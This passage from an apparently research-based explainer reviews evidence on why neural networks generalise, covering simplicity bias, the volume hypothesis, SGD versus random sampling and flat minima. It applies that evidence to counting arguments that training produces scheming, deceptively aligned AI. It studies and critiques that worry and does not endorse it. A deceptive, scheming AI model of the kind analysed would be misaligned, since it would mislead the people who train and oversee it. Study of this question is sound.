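They used the probability of the true labels in a PAC-Bayes bound on the error. For one type of network on yes/no tasks, the bound was 13.4% for handwritten digits, where the measured error was 2.3%, and 48.5% for CIFAR-10, where it was 32.0%. These bounds assume that training finds functions roughly in proportion to their probability, and they depend on the variance chosen for the random weights. When the experimenters used the much smaller variance that they measured in trained networks, the bounds rose above 50%, which is no better than guessing.

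### Weakening the preference

A network could favour simple functions and generalise well without the first causing the second. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested for a causal link in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* by varying the strength of the preference. Their ten-layer network for seven-bit functions used tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve. When such a network starts with large random weights, it is in a regime physicists call chaotic, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer and similar inputs can end up with unrelated outputs.

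When the weights were drawn with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its Lempel–Ziv complexity. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. These trends cancel, so a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. If every function were equally likely, almost all the probability would be on the most complex functions.

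With a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function, but this did not offset the much larger number of complex functions. For example, if probability fell as $2^{-0.8K}$ instead of $2^{-K}$, the total probability of the functions with complexity $K$ would grow as $2^{0.2K}$, and those with complexity 120 would be about a million times as probable in total as those with complexity 20.

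Mingard and colleagues trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points, and tested them on the other 64. When the true function was simple, the chaotic version had a much higher test error and typically found functions more complex than the true one. The other version typically found functions that were too simple. The gap in test error narrowed as the true function became more complex, and both versions did badly on the most complex functions.

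In another experiment, they discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. For a learner that picks uniformly among the functions that fit, the error grew in proportion to the limit. For the network with the stronger preference for simplicity, the error hardly changed once the limit exceeded the complexity of the true function, because the network rarely learned more complex functions even though it could.

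These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because they keep the data, training method and architecture the same. Larger initial weights might still affect training in other ways. To check this, Mingard and colleagues combined the frequencies from random networks with an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The combination predicted the complexity of the trained networks' functions quite accurately, so the initial preference explains much of the difference.

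They found the same pattern in networks trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. Test error rose with larger initial weights and with more layers, both of which make a tanh network more chaotic. They could show that large weights make complex functions more likely in these networks, but could not calculate the prediction for trained networks.

Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), reports Zipf's law across a range of networks and proves that a prior of this form is necessary for efficient learning. Zipf's law is consistent with the cancellation described above. If about $2^K$ functions are at least as simple as a given one, its rank is about $2^K$, so a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$ is inversely proportional to rank, as Zipf's law states.

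### Redundant weights

Simple functions may be more probable because more parameter settings compute them. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, an informal explanation of this research, calculated the exact share of settings that compute some of the two-bit neuron's functions, drawing its three parameters uniformly from a cube. Again, over a quarter of the settings compute "always yes", while 2/48 compute "yes if either bit is 1" and 1/48 compute "yes if both bits are 1".

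It makes sense that the constant function has the largest share, but the difference between the shares of "either" and "both" has little to do with simplicity. One function becomes the other if we swap 0 with 1 in the inputs and yes with no in the output. Their shares would be equal if we coded the bits as −1 and 1, so even here the measure depends partly on how the designer represents the inputs.

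Larger networks have another source of redundancy. If a hidden unit has an outgoing weight of 10, we can replace it with two copies with outgoing weights of 6.62 and 3.38, and the network still computes the same function. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues found exactly this split in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) when they trained a three-unit network to imitate a two-unit one. In a ten-unit network trained for a similar task, eight units formed two groups of copies and the outputs of the remaining two cancelled out.

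A function that needs only a few units leaves more units free to split in this way. Sareen and colleagues suggest that this is why networks generalise rather than memorise noise. If a simple rule produced the data and someone added errors to the labels, a network would typically need far more units to fit the errors than to compute the rule. Computing the rule should therefore leave more units free, so more parameter settings should compute it.

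Sareen and colleagues did not prove this last claim. Exact copies take up no volume, because two random weights are almost never equal, so the relevant measure is how many settings lie close to an exact solution. They proved that, beyond a certain width, widening a network makes a random starting point more likely to be close to an exact solution. But they derived this for networks with one input and one output, and did not compare the volumes of simple and complex functions. They describe their analysis as an existence result about good solutions, not a proof that training finds them.

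### Activation functions and low frequencies

A network's units can also favour simple functions. A smooth function of a continuous input, written as a sum of waves, consists mostly of low-frequency ones. Researchers had found that networks tend to learn the low-frequency part of a function first during training, which they call spectral bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a related preference in untrained networks.

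In one experiment, researchers gave networks with random weights a grid of two-dimensional inputs and drew the outputs as a greyscale picture. They measured the average frequency of the waves in the picture, the average order of the polynomials needed to reproduce it, and its Lempel–Ziv complexity. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions by all three measures, regardless of their number of layers or the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, complexity rose steeply with depth and the size of the weights.

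The reason is easiest to see in a single unit. Multiplying a ReLU's input by ten makes its output ten times as large without changing its shape, whereas doing the same to a sine unit produces ten times as many waves over the same range of inputs.

Other components also affect the complexity of random networks. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lower complexity. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, stops large weights from raising it. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, raises it. Width had no effect, which is some evidence against spare units being the main source of the preference, since wider random networks would then be expected to compute simpler functions.

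Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each frequency. With random weights, it produced functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless for learning because it had no preference for any level of complexity.

A preference for simplicity is not always helpful. In another experiment, networks received lists of integers and answered a yes/no question about their sum in clock arithmetic. ReLU networks learned the lowest-frequency version of the task. On the two higher-frequency versions, they could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new data. Some networks with other units learned all three versions after the experimenters adjusted the scale of the units' inputs, but others still failed, so a suitable level of complexity isn't enough for generalisation.

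Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation became popular because researchers kept the designs that worked on real data. If so, this selection helps explain why networks suit so many tasks, even if not every possible network favours simplicity.

### Transformers and larger networks

Transformers have many of the same components as smaller networks. Teney and colleagues drew random weights for GPT-2, gave it one random token and had it generate 100 more. The average complexity over 1,000 such sequences was fairly low, and it changed with the type of unit much as it had in the smaller networks. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews further evidence, including findings that transformers are more strongly biased towards simplicity than LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences.

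Much of this work measures sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would change the answer if one flipped them individually. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, compare three functions of $N$ bits:

- PARITY gives the answer yes if the number of ones is even. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so every input has a sensitivity of $N$.
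- FIRST repeats the first bit. Every input has a sensitivity of 1.
- MAJORITY gives the answer yes if there are more ones than zeros. Most long inputs have a sensitivity of 0, because no single bit can change which side has the majority.

Kövér and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

inputs of sensitivity 0 once $N$ is large enough, where $L$ is the number of layers and $D$ is the number of values the network stores for each position. PARITY and FIRST have no such inputs. On long enough inputs, the settings that compute them therefore make up none of the parameter space's volume, even though both functions are very short to describe.

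This result concerns the limit of very long inputs and assumes that the network keeps its answers a fixed distance from the boundary between yes and no. It also leaves out a small number that practical networks add in layer normalisation to avoid dividing by zero. With that number included, the mathematics rules out every function whose output depends on the input, including MAJORITY, for long enough inputs. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about which functions transformers can learn at ordinary lengths. In experiments at moderate lengths, trained transformers learned FIRST and MAJORITY but not PARITY. Transformers with random weights also had low sensitivity on most inputs at these lengths, and the preference for low sensitivity persisted after training.

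A strong preference for simple functions can also make learning harder. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work showing that transformers fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy data sets because their preference for simplicity is so extreme.

There is evidence that large networks prefer simple outputs, but nobody has measured how probable particular functions are in these networks. The small experiments establish the exponential pattern for yes/no functions, and the image experiments show something similar for labels on a limited set of images. Neither set of experiments shows how much of a large language model's behaviour comes from its initial preference. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that training introduces.

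### Measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so these studies all have to use substitutes, which detect only some of the ways a function can be compressed. A commenter on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* objected that it was therefore misleading to say that functions with low Kolmogorov complexity take up more of the parameter space. Mingard agreed in the same thread that Kolmogorov complexity is not the best measure here.

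Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several substitutes and found that they correlate but detect different regularities. Entropy depends only on the proportion of yes answers, so a list that alternates between yes and no has the maximum entropy, although it is easy to compress. Among functions with equal numbers of yes and no answers, the network still learned those with low Lempel–Ziv complexity better, so entropy misses something that affects how well the network learns.

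The differences can change which of two functions counts as simpler. The table below compares four functions of seven bits. The second column gives the number of times input bits appear in the shortest formula that is a list of alternatives, such as "bits 1 and 2, or bits 3 and 4". The third gives the number of two-input logic gates in a small circuit for the function.

| Function | Length of formula | Logic gates | Average sensitivity |
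|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FIRST | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | 140 | 20 or fewer | about 2.2 |
| PARITY | 448 | 6 | 7 |

PARITY needs the longest formula because all 64 inputs with an even number of ones must be listed separately, but it can need fewer gates than MAJORITY. Transformers learned MAJORITY more easily than PARITY, which is consistent with MAJORITY's lower sensitivity and shorter formula. Mingard's thesis proves that the formulas correspond exactly to a discrete type of network, in which random weights exponentially favour functions with short formulas. Formula length is therefore a natural measure of simplicity for that network, but not a universal one.

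For trained networks of practical size, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, propose a measure called effective degree. They blend pairs of data points in different proportions, fit a polynomial to the network's outputs along the path between them, and calculate

$$\mathrm{ED} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} |c_k|\,k,$$

where $c_k$ is the coefficient of the polynomial's $k$th term. They then average this over many paths. A network whose outputs change almost in a straight line has a low effective degree, while one whose outputs fluctuate has a high one.

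Across 27 combinations of settings for a standard image network trained on CIFAR-10, effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. It also rose with the gap in fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that connects images with text. In those CLIP models, measures of how sharply the error rises around a solution correlated with the gap in the wrong direction. Zhang and colleagues reported the better of two versions of their measure in each case, so the correlations may be somewhat inflated. Because the paths run between data points, a network could also behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs without affecting its effective degree.

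These differences matter when someone argues that training favours a goal because it is simple. Suppose a system follows one rule on all but a millionth of the possible 1,000-bit inputs and a different rule on the rest. The exception changes the system's average sensitivity by at most 0.002, but the condition for switching lengthens a program however rarely it applies. Average sensitivity and program length could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a system that behaves well except on rare occasions is much more complex than one that always behaves well. A short description in words is even weaker evidence that training favours a goal, since PARITY also has a short description.

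### A prior that does not depend on a definition of simplicity

$P(f)$, the distribution from which training starts, is defined without any of these complexity measures. Researchers use them only to describe and predict it.

The distribution also lets us avoid the circular argument of inferring from generalisation that networks prefer simple functions, then using that preference to explain why they generalise. We can measure how often random networks compute each function without testing any trained network on new data, so the measurement is independent evidence about why networks generalise.

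$P(f)$ can also serve as the prior in the Occam bound. By Zipf's law, the thousandth most common seven-bit function has a probability of about $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. If it fits 64 random training examples, its error is at most 25% with 99% confidence. Under a uniform prior over functions, the bound would exceed 100%. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a prior concentrated on simple functions plays the same role in such bounds as a small hypothesis class, however many weights the network has.

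The experiments therefore make it reasonable to use $P(f)$ as a starting point for predictions about small networks, provided that training roughly follows it. A counting argument about goals would also need the share of parameter settings that lead to scheming. Direct sampling cannot provide this, because a random network would almost never do well on a demanding task. Developers also fine-tune language models from weights that are already trained, so the relevant prior is the one produced by that earlier training, which the experiments with random weights have not measured.

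## Is it the architecture or the training method that makes networks generalise?

Both the architecture and the training method contribute. In small experiments, parameter settings drawn at random from those that fit the training data do much better than chance on new data, so the architecture alone produces a good deal of generalisation. Gradient training usually does better still. This gap is a problem for arguments that count parameter settings, because they predict what training produces only if training picks settings roughly in proportion to their volume, the share of parameter space they fill.

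Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, split the odds between two outcomes into two factors. Let $A$ and $B$ be regions of parameter space in which every setting fits the training data. At the end of training,

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{\mu_0(A)}{\mu_0(B)} \times \frac{r(A)}{r(B)},$$

where $\mu_0(A)$ is the probability that the random starting weights already lie in $A$, and $r(A)$ is the average factor by which training raises the probability of the settings in $A$. A count gives only the ratio of volumes, $\mu_0(A)/\mu_0(B)$.

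Suppose, with invented numbers, that schemers take up 1,000 times as much parameter space as other models that do equally well in training. If training is 10,000 times as likely to reach any given one of the other models' settings as any given one of the schemers', the odds are 10 to 1 against a schemer.

### Versions of the volume hypothesis

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, by Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko, defines the volume hypothesis roughly as the claim that, among parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise take up most of the volume. This claim is only about the parameter space, so it could be true even if volume had no effect on which settings SGD finds.

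Scherlis and Belrose use the same name for claims about training. In the strongest version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at a setting depends only on the prior and on how well the setting fits the data. If $A$ and $B$ fit equally well, $r(A)/r(B)$ is 1. They think this version is probably false for real networks. For example, in a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor, gradient descent removes differences across the valley much faster than differences along it, so the final weights don't follow the Bayesian distribution.

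They find two weaker versions more plausible. One is that the probability of training ending in a basin is proportional to the basin's volume, even if some points within the basin are more likely than others. The other is only that the ratio of volumes matters more than $r(A)/r(B)$.

The two studies also measure different volumes. Pakman and colleagues estimate the volume of all the parameter settings that fit the training data, broken down by test accuracy. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the neighbourhood around one trained network in which every setting behaves almost exactly as that network does.

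### Poisoned networks

Gradient training can produce networks that fit their training data but fail on new data. In *Understanding Generalization Through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) "poisoned" networks by adding a term to the usual penalty for training errors that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of examples. Gradient descent can therefore reach parameter settings that generalise badly, so ordinary training must avoid them for some reason other than their being unreachable.

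Huang and colleagues investigated whether the reason was the size of the basins, the regions around each network where the training loss stays low. In one task with points arranged in a spiral and another with photographs of house numbers, the poisoned networks had much smaller basins than the normal ones. If SGD is more likely to end up in a large basin, this could explain why it rarely finds the bad networks by itself.

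In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained an image network with 11 gradient methods and 2 others. All 13 generalised far better than a linear model, which suggests no particular optimiser is responsible. But some methods generalised better than others, and most used gradients, so they could share a bias.

### Guessing until the data fit

A more direct test compares SGD with a method that doesn't use gradients. The method draws parameter settings at random from the distribution of initial weights and keeps those that make no errors on the training data. This is Bayesian sampling with that distribution as the prior. In 2021, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and two colleagues argued that SGD behaves approximately like a Bayesian sampler. However, their approximation assumes infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object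 that it therefore doesn't apply to practical ones.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, sampled finite networks directly. Their "guess and check" method draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, and redraws them all until the network gets every training example right. With small training sets, its test accuracy was comparable to SGD's. They concluded that explaining generalisation does not require any bias from gradient descent.

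Teney and colleagues traced the result to the architecture. They reproduced it with a different loss function, but not with their network that has no preference for any level of complexity. Random settings that fit the data therefore generalise only if the architecture already favours suitable functions.

Guess and check soon takes too much computation. A random yes/no function has a one in 65,536 chance of fitting 16 examples, and a one in 4.3 billion chance of fitting 32. Networks don't match these figures exactly, but the number of guesses needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples.

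Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found that Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD poorly. They trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and used each method to find 2,000 networks that classified all 16 correctly. When the initial weights came from the range −1 to 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights, SGD averaged 96.3%.

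Large initial weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network gets all the training images right. The gradients are then tiny and SGD almost stops, though the boundary between the two digits may still run close to some training images. With smaller weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from them. The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer of this network by a positive number doesn't change its answers.

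Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted the training data perfectly, yet SGD improved their test accuracy in almost every case, so it does more than find weights that fit the data.

They infer that settings which generalise as well as SGD's fill only a small part of the space. But the random networks' 82.8% is far above the 50% expected if every function were equally likely. On this task, the architecture accounts for the rise from 50% to about 83%, and SGD for most of what remains. Whether the volume hypothesis holds here depends on how accurate a network must be to count as generalising.

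Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of their networks, using up to 32 training images. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but their accuracy under guess and check stayed about the same. Width also didn't change the chance that a random network fits the data. Deeper networks did worse under guess and check, and either worse or the same under SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, but expect that depth could help with more data.

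Chiang and colleagues concluded that widening a network increases the volume of weight settings that generalise well. They compared networks whose loss was equal after adjusting for the size of their weights. Peleg and Hein instead adjusted for how fast the output can change with the input, and found the opposite trend. The average accuracy of all the random networks that fit the training data is safer evidence, because it doesn't depend on either adjustment.

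### Estimating volume by simulation

Physicists have methods for estimating how many states of a system have a given energy, even when those states are too rare to find by chance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied such methods to neural networks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They treated the weights like the positions of molecules and estimated the volume of weight settings for each combination of training loss and test performance. The entropy in their title is the logarithm of this volume.

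Their results favour the volume hypothesis more strongly than those of any other experiment. According to Pakman and colleagues' summary, in many of the models tested, the most common test performance among settings with low training loss was similar to or better than that of highly optimised SGD. The version published in 2026 reports that high-volume states generally did better than SGD across four tasks. The advantage was greater in narrow networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

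Pakman and colleagues suspected that Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang's team because the two groups used different amounts of data. To test training sets of intermediate size, they used networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1. A network with $N$ weights then has exactly $2^N$ possible settings, so a uniform count is well defined. Their networks had between 75,958 and 151,862 weights, so even the smallest had about $10^{22{,}866}$ possible settings.

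They wanted to estimate $g(A,Q)$, the number of settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The Wang–Landau algorithm does this with a random walk:

1. Start with the same estimate of $g$ for every combination of accuracies.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and calculate the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
3. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\ g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$. Otherwise keep the old weights.
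4. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor $f$, which starts at about 2.718, and record the visit.
5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace $f$ by its square root, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when $f$ is almost exactly 1.

An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time among the most common settings. Step 4 makes the walk less likely to return to combinations it has already visited often. If one combination has a million times as many settings as another, its estimate must become a million times as large before the walk visits both equally often. The final estimates are therefore proportional to the true numbers of settings.

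Pakman and colleagues ran several walks at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy and swapped networks between them. The walks covered only networks with at most five training errors, and only a ten-percentage-point range of test accuracies around the most common one. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

The experiments used images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Each dataset has ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. Each cell in the table below gives three test accuracies in per cent. The first is the most common accuracy among all settings that fit the training data, which random sampling would almost always find. The second is the average accuracy of gradient descent on the full training set, and the third is the average accuracy of SGD.

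| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| Digits, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Clothing, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
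| Clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

SGD's average lead over random sampling falls from about 23 percentage points with 30 examples to 10 with 300 and 8.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. With more data, the test accuracies of the settings that fit the training data cluster more closely around the most common value.

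The averages make the trend look clearer than it is. Between 300 and 600 examples, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six rows, although its accuracy varied so much between runs that these increases could be noise. The lead also shrinks partly because both methods approach 100% accuracy. Random sampling makes on average about 1.5 times as many errors as SGD at all three sizes.

The amount of data may also not fully explain the disagreement with Yang and colleagues. They found tasks where random sampling does better than SGD, but in the table it does worse in every cell, even with 600 examples. Other differences, such as two-valued weights, may therefore matter. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from ordinary ones with continuous weights.

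In these networks, the advantage of gradient training doesn't seem to come from the randomness that small batches add to SGD. Full-batch gradient descent, which doesn't have that randomness, beat SGD in 16 of the table's 18 cells.

### The neighbourhood of a trained network

These experiments all use networks much smaller than a language model. Scherlis and Belrose can estimate volumes for larger networks because they examine only the neighbourhood of a single trained network. They move from its weights in a random direction until the outputs differ from the original by more than a small threshold, and record the distance $r$. For a network with $n$ weights, the volume of the neighbourhood is proportional to the average of $r^n$ over many directions. They then weight this volume by the distribution of the initial weights, which gives the probability that randomly drawn initial weights fall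 in the neighbourhood.

The exponent makes the estimate very sensitive to distance. With a million weights, a direction in which the distance is 1% longer contributes about $10^{4{,}321}$ times as much. A sample of a few hundred directions will probably miss those with the longest distances, so the estimate is usually far too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling the flatter directions more often, but they don't know how much error remains.

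For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. Specifying an event that unlikely takes about 1.2 billion bits, more than the roughly 1 billion needed to store the weights in the usual 32-bit format, so the estimate is useless for an Occam bound. It also covers only one neighbourhood, although other regions, such as those reached by reordering units, compute the same function.

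Comparisons between networks may still be informative if the errors are similar. Scherlis and Belrose trained a normal and a poisoned version of an image network with 3.4 million weights. The poisoned version ended with a smaller neighbourhood, as Huang and colleagues had found in other networks. Scherlis and Belrose could detect the difference using only training images on which the two versions behaved alike. But the poisoned version had the larger neighbourhood for much of training, apparently because the poisoning slowed its learning. A large neighbourhood can therefore also mean that a network has learned little.

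### Flat and sharp minima

A minimum is a point where the training loss is lower than at nearby points. It is flat if large changes to the weights raise the loss only a little, and sharp if small changes raise it a lot. Flatness has a large effect on volume, since doubling the width of a basin in each of $N$ directions multiplies its volume by $2^N$. Many researchers expect flat minima to generalise better, partly because their weights need less precision and so take fewer bits to describe.

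Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that the link between larger basins and better generalisation can fail when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data. They trained one set of networks on all 60,000 MNIST training images and another on only 60 of them. Both sets fitted the 60 images, but the networks trained on all the images classified 97.7% of new images correctly, compared with 67.5% for the others. The more accurate networks nevertheless had much smaller basins when these were measured using only the loss on the 60 images.

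Training on 60 images never finds a network that is 97.7% accurate, though such networks exist, and their small basins could explain why. This counts against the rule that flat minima generalise better, but it supports the idea that training favours large volumes. Adding data shrinks the basins of the worse networks faster, until the better networks have the largest basins.

Flatness can still help when the training set is fixed. Fan and colleagues report that an optimiser designed to seek flat minima found larger basins and gave modestly better accuracy. They also confirmed that poisoning shrinks basins, even when the poisoned examples equal only about 3% of the original data. Adding correct data shrinks basins too, but less. A network with a small basin may therefore have learned something wrong, or it may have learned more.

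Flatness also depends on how the weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves the function unchanged but can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one. Fan and colleagues adjust their measurements for the scale of each layer, which reduces the problem.

In two tasks, spiral classification and clock arithmetic, networks trained on enough data had smaller basins than networks trained on still more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that the small basins may be so numerous that they fill more space in total than the larger ones. This possibility makes the volume hypothesis hard to test by measuring one basin at a time.

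The same difficulty arises with grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. Fan and colleagues found that the basin shrinks steadily as test accuracy rises. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, which extends work by Yang and colleagues, instead reports that high-volume states generalise better and gradient methods get stuck in bad minima. Both results could be right if the region that generalises well consists of many small basins.

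### Is the volume hypothesis an explanation?

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume is "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation of generalisation. Whether a network generalises depends on the true answers to new inputs, which the architecture and the training set don't determine. In the two-bit neuron example, most of the settings that fit the training set generalise under one true answer to the remaining input and fail under the other, although their volume is the same. Once we specify the true answers, it explains little to say that random settings generalise because most settings do.

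The criticism is fair for the claim about the space. A better explanation is that the architecture gives simple functions more volume and that the true function is simple. Pakman and colleagues accordingly treat the volume hypothesis as a consequence of the preference for simplicity. But the criticism does not apply to the claim that SGD picks settings in proportion to their volume. That claim is well defined and could be false, and Peleg and Hein found a task where SGD does not pick settings this way.

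### What remains of counting parameter settings

A recent theorem supports counting parameter settings as a way to predict generalisation. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$, and draw its weights uniformly from all those within a fixed range that fit $n$ training examples. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ computes nearly the true function, then with high probability the share of new inputs that the large network gets wrong is at most about

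$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. Here a wrong answer is one that misses the true value by more than a set tolerance.

The proof shows that one can embed the small network in the large one in a vast number of ways. Earlier theorems of this kind assumed that each weight could take only finitely many values, because exact copies of the small network have no volume when weights are continuous. Madhow and Wang therefore prove that the weights can vary slightly without changing the outputs much. These near copies fill far more volume than the settings that fit the examples but generalise badly.

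Suppose the large network has 10 layers of 1,000 units and the small one has 3 layers of 10. The bound then requires more than 300,000 examples to guarantee anything, and considerably more with the constants and logarithms included. That is still far fewer than the large network's roughly 9 million weights. Wrong labels weaken the guarantee. If a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound is roughly $W\epsilon$, so for this network it is useful only if well under one label in a thousand is wrong.

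Counting parameter settings therefore avoids the parody's mistake of counting functions. If a small network explains the data, the count correctly predicts generalisation, and random settings do far better than chance in the experiments, consistent with this prediction. But the theorem concerns random settings, not SGD, so it doesn't constrain the factor $r(A)/r(B)$.

That factor can be very large even when the two methods have similar accuracy. For the base network with 600 digits, random sampling would almost always give a test accuracy near 75%, because the number of settings falls steeply on either side. Full-batch gradient descent gave 88.5%, typically varying by only half a point. Counting settings would therefore have given the normal result of training an extremely low probability. If counting can be that wrong about test accuracy, then even if schemers took up 1,000 times the volume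 of other models, we couldn't conclude that training will probably produce a schemer. The error could go in either direction, because a bias towards better test accuracy doesn't distinguish between models with the same test accuracy.

One could avoid this problem by measuring the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, rather than the volume that the final weights fill. Scherlis and Belrose point out that this share corresponds almost exactly to the probability that SGD produces the behaviour. They suggest estimating it from how small changes in the starting weights affect the final ones, but leave this to future work.

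## Do misalignment arguments presuppose that trained algorithms generalise?

Counting arguments for scheming presuppose in two ways that trained algorithms generalise. First, scheming requires planning, and a system that only repeats memorised answers cannot plan. Second, the measure used for counting must predict generalisation, because a measure that predicts memorising is a bad guide to what training produces. But an argument can meet both conditions and still give scheming a probability of 10% or 60%, depending on the inductive biases it assumes.

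### No overfitting, no schemers

In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger wrote that the absence of overfitting is "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely". Networks tend to learn simple patterns instead of memorising, and Hubinger considers deception a simple strategy that compresses a lot of data. Hubinger would worry much less about deception if networks overfitted more, though such networks would also be less capable.

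The experiments with random networks support the premise about simple patterns, but the premise about deception is weaker. Deception presumably compresses the data because a system with a long-term goal can use its knowledge of the world to work out the right behaviour in each training situation, instead of storing a separate rule for each. An aligned system that plans can do the same, and in Hubinger's calculation the world model and the search procedure take the same number of bits in both systems. The absence of overfitting therefore favours both kinds of planner over a network that memorises, but not the deceptive planner over the aligned one.

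A later reviewer on the same thread made the related claim that, without simplicity or some other distribution over inductive biases, there is nothing well defined to count. A sceptic asked what the counting then adds to the argument. If every lottery ticket has the same chance and most tickets lose, yours will probably lose, but the inference fails without equal chances. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its exact bias is wrong, yet one can be about 95% sure that the chance of heads is between 0.57 and 0.63.

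The reviewer, who was not a great fan of the term "counting argument", answered that one can still count if one multiplies each number by the relevant probability. The reviewer thought that unwanted ways of generalising would still vastly outweigh the wanted ones on any reasonable version of the networks' prior. The sceptic asked why this would not also rule out image classifiers, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages other than the one used in their instruction training. This is a fair test, because a measure implying that developers almost never get what they want from training conflicts with what they already get on ordinary tasks.

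### Where the reasoning becomes circular

Hubinger applies the same test to any mathematical model of training, arguing that predicting generalisation may be the most basic thing such a model should get right. Taking generalisation as an observed fact, or using it to choose a prior, is an ordinary use of evidence. The reasoning becomes circular only if someone then derives generalisation from that prior.

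A related mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose two priors start out equally probable, and the first makes the test results 100 times as probable as the second does. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of the first. It would be wrong to cite the same results again as confirmation of the first prior and move to 10,000 to 1.

Another commenter argued that the success of today's networks doesn't show it was wrong to expect overfitting, because they avoid it through techniques that people worked hard to find. The commenter added that nobody yet has corresponding techniques for preventing scheming.

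This is partly right. Networks in the random-label experiment generalised when trained on the true labels, even without the usual safeguards against overfitting, but researchers had already selected designs that worked. Testing on new examples lets them discard designs that do badly, but not designs that tend to produce schemers, because schemers also do well on those tests.

### A distribution over inductive biases

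Greenblatt reads Carlsmith's hazy argument as one that applies, to some extent, to a wide range of possible inductive biases. One can make this precise by giving each bias a weight:

$$P(h) = \sum_b w(b)\,P_b(h).$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about the trained network, $P_b(h)$ is its probability if training has the bias $b$, and $w(b)$ is the probability that training has that bias. After an observation $E$, we multiply each $w(b)$ by $P_b(E)$ and rescale the results to sum to one.

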